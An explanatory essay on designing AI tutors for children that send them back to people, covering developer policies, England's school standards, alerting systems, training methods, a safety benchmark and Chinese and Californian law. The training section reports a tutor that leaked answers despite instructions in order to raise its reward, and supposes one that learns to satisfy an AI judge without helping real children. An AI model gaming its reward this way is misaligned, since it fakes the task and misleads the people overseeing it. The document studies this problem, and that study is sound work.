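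OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to follow their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality". Instead, models follow a chain of command. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. If an adult wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without asking him to justify himself. In a school's tutoring program, the child is the user, at the bottom of the chain. Parents and teachers have no place of their own in it and must act through settings or the developer.

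OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put safety first, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what to expect. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, advised that young people might benefit from AI if they balance it with the human contact that development requires. Users of every age were already covered by a section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Developers and users cannot switch this section off because it is at the highest level of the chain of command.

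OpenAI went further in August. Under the rules in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. When a teenager seems to want a shortcut through an assignment, the product can steer him towards working through it step by step, and parents can set hours when it does so by default. OpenAI has thus moved some way from serving the child's momentary wishes towards serving his longer-term interests.

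Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by contrast, describes its model's character more than a chain of command. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to care about the people it talks to. The document warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests while harming their long-term ones. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to.

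If Nadia mentions her friend in the middle of a fractions lesson, no rule about homework will cover it, and a model with good general judgment might handle it better. But a parent can read rules and notice when the program breaks one. Both companies use some rules and some judgment. As already described, the test of reflection is weaker for children because their reflective judgment is still forming. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly with adults in mind. The company requires users of its own app to be at least 18, and asks Claude to use sensible judgment if it meets minors through other companies' products.

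OpenAI's rules for teenagers start at age 13, so neither company has published a full account of what its model should aim at with a ten-year-old. Tutoring companies and schools have to write that part themselves, and many schools have little guidance to work from. *Designing AI responsibly for youth starts with systems design* (Adeloju, 2026) describes a review of official guidance on AI in American schools and elsewhere. That guidance mostly dealt with false statements, bias and overreliance, and far less often with the risk that a child would grow attached to a chatbot or lose the habit of turning to people. The developers' rulebooks cover these last two risks better than much of the guidance that schools receive.

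Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents intend. Anthropic promises to report the gaps, and OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says its new under-18 tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. These are sensible places to start, but a model could pass all of these tests while its users spent less and less time with other people.

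## How can a tutor be built and tested to send children back to people?

A company that wants its tutor to protect a child's relationships with people has to turn that aim into features, train the model to use them, and test whether they work. Many of these features are handoffs, in which the tutor sends the child to a person or alerts one.

An AI can hand a child over to a person with a single sentence. When Gremmy, the AI toy mentioned earlier, sent a five-year-old to look for a charger, it didn't suggest asking a parent. Shah and Murphy-Reuter want manufacturers to build in cues that send a child to a trusted adult at such moments. If Gremmy had said "Ask a grown-up to help", the boy wouldn't have been looking for cables and sockets alone. A low battery is an easy case because every manufacturer can predict it. A tutor also has to recognise moments that nobody listed in advance, such as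 a remark about a lost friend in the middle of a fractions problem.

### What England expects of school software

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for AI in schools in England. The department published the first version in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026. Education secretary Bridget Phillipson announced the additions. One purpose, according to the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, was to make sure products direct pupils to human support when they need it.

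The section on emotional and social development says that a product should not imply that it has feelings, consciousness or an identity. That rules out most names, avatars and characters. The product should not try to form a personal relationship with a child or use phrases such as "No one else will understand", and it should remind the child that AI can't replace human relationships.

The section on manipulation prohibits flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, and the use of guilt or fear to motivate. A product may not tell a child that her classmates have already finished, or prolong a session to increase engagement or revenue, but it may award a badge for completing a task. A cartoon owl that looks sad when Nadia logs off would break several of these rules. The first Eedi trial's instruction not to let students know the tutor was a bot would be hard to reconcile with the rule against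 deception.

The standards are guidance, but some of the laws they cite are binding. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) reports that many of the additions reflect what students asked for in a consultation. Davies suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them. Suppliers may also struggle to interpret them. The department is working with Oxford researchers to collect practical examples, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined ones.

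### Limits, memory and reminders

The simplest way to keep a tutor from becoming a confidant is to limit it to schoolwork. Under the English standards, everything the program asks should serve the learning task, and it should not draw a child into talking about her feelings. The developers of Rori, the mathematics tutor tested in Ghana, also kept its conversations to mathematics. But a limit on topics only stops the program from inviting a child to confide in it. If Nadia mentions her friend anyway and the program replies "Let's get back to fractions", it has followed the rule but left her with nobody to talk to. The program also needs a way to send her to a person, such as a kind sentence and a suggestion of someone to tell.

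The standards also call for time limits, with prompts to take a break and a hard stop that only a teacher or administrator can lift. These limits would seldom affect the school tutors in the trials described earlier, which children used for about an hour a week at most. They matter more for general chatbots at home. Even there, a time limit doesn't ensure that children spend the freed time with other people. When the program stops at seven o'clock, Nadia may talk to her mother or watch videos.

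A tutor that stores little about a child's life gives her less reason to treat it as a friend. Under the standards, a product should store only what helps her learn or what the school needs for monitoring. It could therefore record that Nadia adds denominators, but not her jokes or her friend's name. Without such records, the tutor can't detect that she has brought up the same quarrel three weeks in a row. The standards have the monitoring system track such patterns instead, so the school may still learn of them.

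The standards offer "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this" as an example reminder. It is not known whether children act on such messages. *Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they proposed and tested even fewer. A child who sees the same sentence every ten minutes will probably stop reading it. A more specific prompt seems more likely to work. For example, the program could tell Nadia that Ms Reyes is free until break and that the second line of her working is the one to show her. If Nadia is too embarrassed to ask, the program could help her write the question down.

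### Problems that take two people

A program can also set work that a child can't do alone. Suppose Nadia's tablet shows a bar with half of it shaded, and Leo's shows a bar of the same length with a third shaded. Each child can cut only their own bar, and the program accepts an answer only when both bars have the same number of equal pieces and the shading on each ends at a cut. They have to talk to each other to arrive at six pieces.

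Two children in front of a program won't necessarily talk to each other, though. In studies that Saha and colleagues review, one child often ended up doing the work in groups using AI, and rapid prompts from the program interrupted the discussion. Some children went quiet when classmates used the AI's answers to dismiss their ideas. Children asked the AI questions they would otherwise have asked each other, and quiet pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. The program in the example should therefore say very little and give each child something that the other can't see, so that Leo can't simply take over.

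This kind of work is impossible for a child who practises alone in the evening. The closest substitute is to have her explain a problem to someone at home. Tutor CoPilot avoids this problem by advising the human tutor, so the child talks to a person throughout.

### Alerts and somebody to confide in

When a child may be in danger, a tutor should do more than suggest that she talk to someone. Under the English standards, products should check for signs of distress, including talk of self-harm, sudden spikes in night-time use and phrases such as "no one will help". They should then point the child to support and, where necessary, alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

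Automatic detection is unreliable. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test of systems that screen young people's conversations with AI, in which even the best missed about one risky exchange in three. Suppose the pupils of a large school have 5,000 chats in a week and nine of them should worry an adult. The best system would catch six and miss three. If it also wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the harmless chats, the safeguarding lead would get about 56 alerts, 50 of them false, and might soon start skimming them. A school that buys such a system also has to give somebody time to read the alerts, and shouldn't assume that pupils are safe because none appear.

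Teachers would also get regular reports. Under the standards, these cover how long each child uses the product, how often she tries to get it to think for her, and how much personal and emotional material she shares, without revealing what she wrote. If Nadia typed that her friend had stopped speaking to her, Ms Reyes would learn that Nadia had been sharing personal matters. If Nadia kept returning to the subject, the safeguarding lead might get a notice.

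That could help a child whose trouble nobody had noticed. But a report that a named girl has become emotionally engaged with her mathematics program reveals a lot about her, even if it doesn't quote her. Nadia may learn to type nothing personal, or take her troubles to a chatbot at home that alerts nobody. Saha and colleagues note that research on online safety has moved away from relying on adult surveillance, because restrictive methods can undermine young people's autonomy and trust.

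A child needs someone to confide in, and sometimes she needs that person not to tell her teacher. The program is a poor choice, since it can't come and sit with her, but she may have picked it because every adult she knows would make a fuss. Under the standards, products should direct a distressed child to human help and avoid validating what she says. A badly designed product could do this as coldly as Gabbo, the toy that answered a five-year-old's declaration of love with a reminder about guidelines.

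There is a very strong case for alerting an adult when a child is in danger, but not when she has fallen out with a friend. A school could tell pupils at the start, in words a ten-year-old understands, what the program will always report to an adult. For everything else, the program could offer to help Nadia tell someone and let her choose whom. The choice of adult matters in an emergency too, because the program should not message a parent the child is afraid of.

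### "I" or "this system"

Under the most disputed of the English rules, suppliers should have the program avoid first-person statements such as "I think" and prefer phrases about what "this system" does, except in short role-play exercises such as language practice. The aim is to prevent children from mistaking the program for a person and growing attached to it.

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, doubt that the rule would achieve this. In one experiment they describe, adults found a chatbot equally humanlike and trustworthy whether it called itself "I" or "The system", though giving it a voice did make it seem more human. They also cite the month-long trial of ChatGPT described earlier, in which even an expressive voice left adults no worse off than text. If the pronoun doesn't make a program seem human, and a voice that makes it seem human doesn't harm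 people, the rule may address the wrong problem.

Henkel helped to build Rori, so he has some interest in how strict the rules for tutors are. The evidence he cites is still a fair challenge, but it is about adults. Adults have heard machines say "I" for years and know they are talking to a machine, while some three-year-olds think a voice assistant is alive. The pronoun could therefore matter at three and make no difference at ten. Researchers could test this by giving children of several ages a tutor that says either "I" or "this system", with or without a voice, and then asking them whether it has feelings and whether they would tell it a secret. They should also check whether younger children understand the "this system" version as well as the "I" version, because six-year-olds are not used to hearing sentences like "this system generates suggestions".

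Until somebody runs that experiment, the pronoun rule is an easy precaution with little evidence behind it. Rules against claiming feelings or trying to build a relationship address the worry more directly. The danger of the pronoun rule is that a supplier could replace every "I", keep the warm voice and constant praise, and advertise the product as safe.

### Training a tutor to teach and to hand over

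Developers can write instructions telling a language model to hold back answers or mention a teacher, but models often stop following them. Developers can instead train the behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model tries many replies, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes thousands of practice lessons, many of them bad, so researchers use another language model to play the pupil.

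In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, a 2025 paper on this method, the tutor's score rises when the simulated pupil succeeds and falls, by a penalty the researchers set, when the tutor gives away the solution or teaches badly. With the penalty at zero, the pupil succeeded most often because the tutor leaked the answers, even when its instructions forbade it. Sometimes it did so by asking questions such as "2+3=?" that left the pupil nothing to work out. A larger penalty reduced the leaking, but the pupil then succeeded less often.

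A penalty of this kind has a weakness, which is that a big enough gain can pay for it. Suppose leaking the answer brings a success rate of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.3, while honest teaching brings a success rate of 0.5. Leaking scores 0.6 and wins. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) closes this loophole with two gates. A judge, which is also a language model, reads everything the pupil saw. If the tutor stated something false, confirmed a pupil's mistake or gave the answer away, it gets a fixed penalty however much the pupil improved. If it passes both gates, its reward depends on the learning gain:

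gain = (success after the lesson − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

Dividing the gain by the room for improvement makes progress on a hard problem count as much as progress on an easy one. A pupil who goes from 40 to 70 per cent has made half of the possible progress (0.3 ÷ 0.6), and so has one who goes from 80 to 90 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.2). The reward for a positive gain also includes a multiplier, and the tutor gets a negative score if the pupil gets worse.

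All this works only if the simulated pupil learns as children do. A powerful model playing a ten-year-old already knows how to add fractions, so it may "learn" from a hint that would baffle Nadia. *StudentSim* (2026) addresses this problem in chess, where a program can grade every move. The researchers trained a simulator on records of real students, gave the tutor positions in which a student had gone wrong, and rewarded advice that led the simulator to a better move. The resulting tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student and one given no reinforcement learning. The researchers call it a proof of concept, and the chess setting does not capture how a child may stop trying because she feels stupid.

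To also reward handoffs, developers would need simulated pupils with personal problems as well as misconceptions. A few would hint at something dangerous, some would mention a quarrel, and most would only want to finish their homework. Realistic examples are hard to get because children's disclosures are among the most private records a school holds. The judge would also have to decide whether a handoff was needed and whether the tutor had picked a suitable person.

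The reward would need to include a penalty for unnecessary handoffs, or the tutor would send children away at the slightest sign of trouble. Suppose a missed handoff loses the tutor M points and an unnecessary one loses it N. The tutor then does best by handing over whenever the chance that a child needs a person exceeds N ÷ (M + N). For a possible disclosure of abuse, with M at 50 and N at 1, the threshold is about 2 per cent. For a child who might simply learn more from asking her teacher, with M at 2 and N at 1, it is 33 per cent. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and doing so means judging how much a false alarm matters.

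Some conduct is better handled by a strict rule than by a penalty that other gains can offset. No gain in mathematics, for example, should make up for telling a child to keep a secret from her parents. But no training score can show whether a handoff to a person worked, because the simulation ends when the chat does. If a simulated Nadia agrees to talk to her mother, there is no later conversation to check. The tutor could learn to write sentences that the judge scores highly but real children ignore, and only records of what children did next would reveal this.

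### What a scripted pupil can test

Before a school uses a tutor, someone can at least check how it behaves under pressure. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on mathematics, physics and chemistry for 11 kinds of harm. One kind, which they call pedagogical relationship risk, covers too much trust in the AI's authority, loss of agency and dependence on the AI, and emotional attachment that could displace human relationships.

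In some tests the model answered a single message from a pupil. In others it had a conversation of five to eight turns, in which the pupil's messages pushed it step by step towards a harmful reply. Three AI models judged the results by majority vote. The tested models showed relationship harm in 6 to 29 per cent of single-message cases, depending on the model and subject, and in 50 to 96 per cent of conversations. The average rose from 17.7 to 77.8 per cent, the largest rise for any kind of harm. For GPT-5-mini, the only closed commercial model in the test, the range rose from 9 to 22 per cent in single messages to 88 to 93 per cent in conversations.

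These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on. The judges gave each conversation a single verdict, and a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 17.7 per cent chance of being harmful, 69 per cent of six-reply conversations would contain at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.823⁶). Much of the rise could come from the extra replies alone, and the escalating messages could explain the rest. The score also combines the three relationship risks, which include getting a pupil to accept the tutor's word without thinking, so we can't tell from it how often a model encouraged a child to become attached to it.

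Most of the models were fairly old when the results appeared, and they were general models without the instructions and safeguards a tutoring company would add. Two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample of the outputs and found substantial agreement, so the verdicts probably aren't arbitrary. The test is good for finding replies no child should see, and a company could rerun it after every update.

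A test that uses pupil messages written in advance can't show how replies that invite attachment affect a child's friendships. The messages don't change in response to what the tutor says, and the test includes no break time that a child could spend with the tutor or away from it. Whether such a reply does any harm depends on whether a real child believes it, how often she hears it and who else she has to talk to. Saha and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider research on young people, where tests of safeguards often measured how well the technology performed rather than whether it protected anyone.

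Testing whether handoffs send children back to people would have to involve real classes. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to use a tutor with handoffs for a school year and others to use the same tutor without them. They could record how often pupils approached a teacher and ask every child, at the start and end of the year, whom they play with and whom they would tell about a problem. Classmates' answers would be especially useful because a child who wants to seem popular can't alter them.

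### Rules in China and California

China and California have made binding rules for AI that behaves like a companion. These rules matter here because a tutor with a voice, a memory and a friendly manner begins to resemble a companion.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The Hong Kong China News Agency reports that a provider may not make replacing social contact a goal of its service. This is close to a legal ban on displacement as an alignment target. According to 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), the rules also ban pandering to users and encouraging emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that minors may not have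 AI romantic partners or virtual relatives. But the rules exclude educational tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction, so an ordinary mathematics tutor is exempt.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. On 10 September the governor signed a stricter one, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the new law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law's text, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, though it may still say "I". It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from praising the child excessively, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional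 support, or discouraging her from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult.

| | England's standards | Adam's Law | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Guidance, updated in January | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | In force since July |
| Does it cover a school mathematics tutor? | Yes | Only if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Only if it offers sustained emotional interaction |
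| Time | Default limits and a hard stop | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | Reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Memory | Only what learning or monitoring requires | Memory of past conversations off by default | Users control their personal data |
| When a child seems to be in danger | Alert to the school's safeguarding lead | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct route to a crisis line | Intervention in cases of extreme distress |

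In one respect, Adam's Law treats children's confidences more carefully than the English standards do. A company may notify a parent when it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, but it must tell the child, and it may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. The threshold is high enough to keep an ordinary quarrel private, but a child whose distress falls short of it may get no help from an adult.

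The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education, but it has no similar exemption for schools that teach younger children. Whether it covers a particular tutor therefore depends on what the tutor can do. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law can cover a chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship, if it can remember past conversations and meet a user's social needs when prompted. A company could stay outside the law by building a tutor that keeps no memory of past conversations and discusses only mathematics, which is roughly what the English standards call for.
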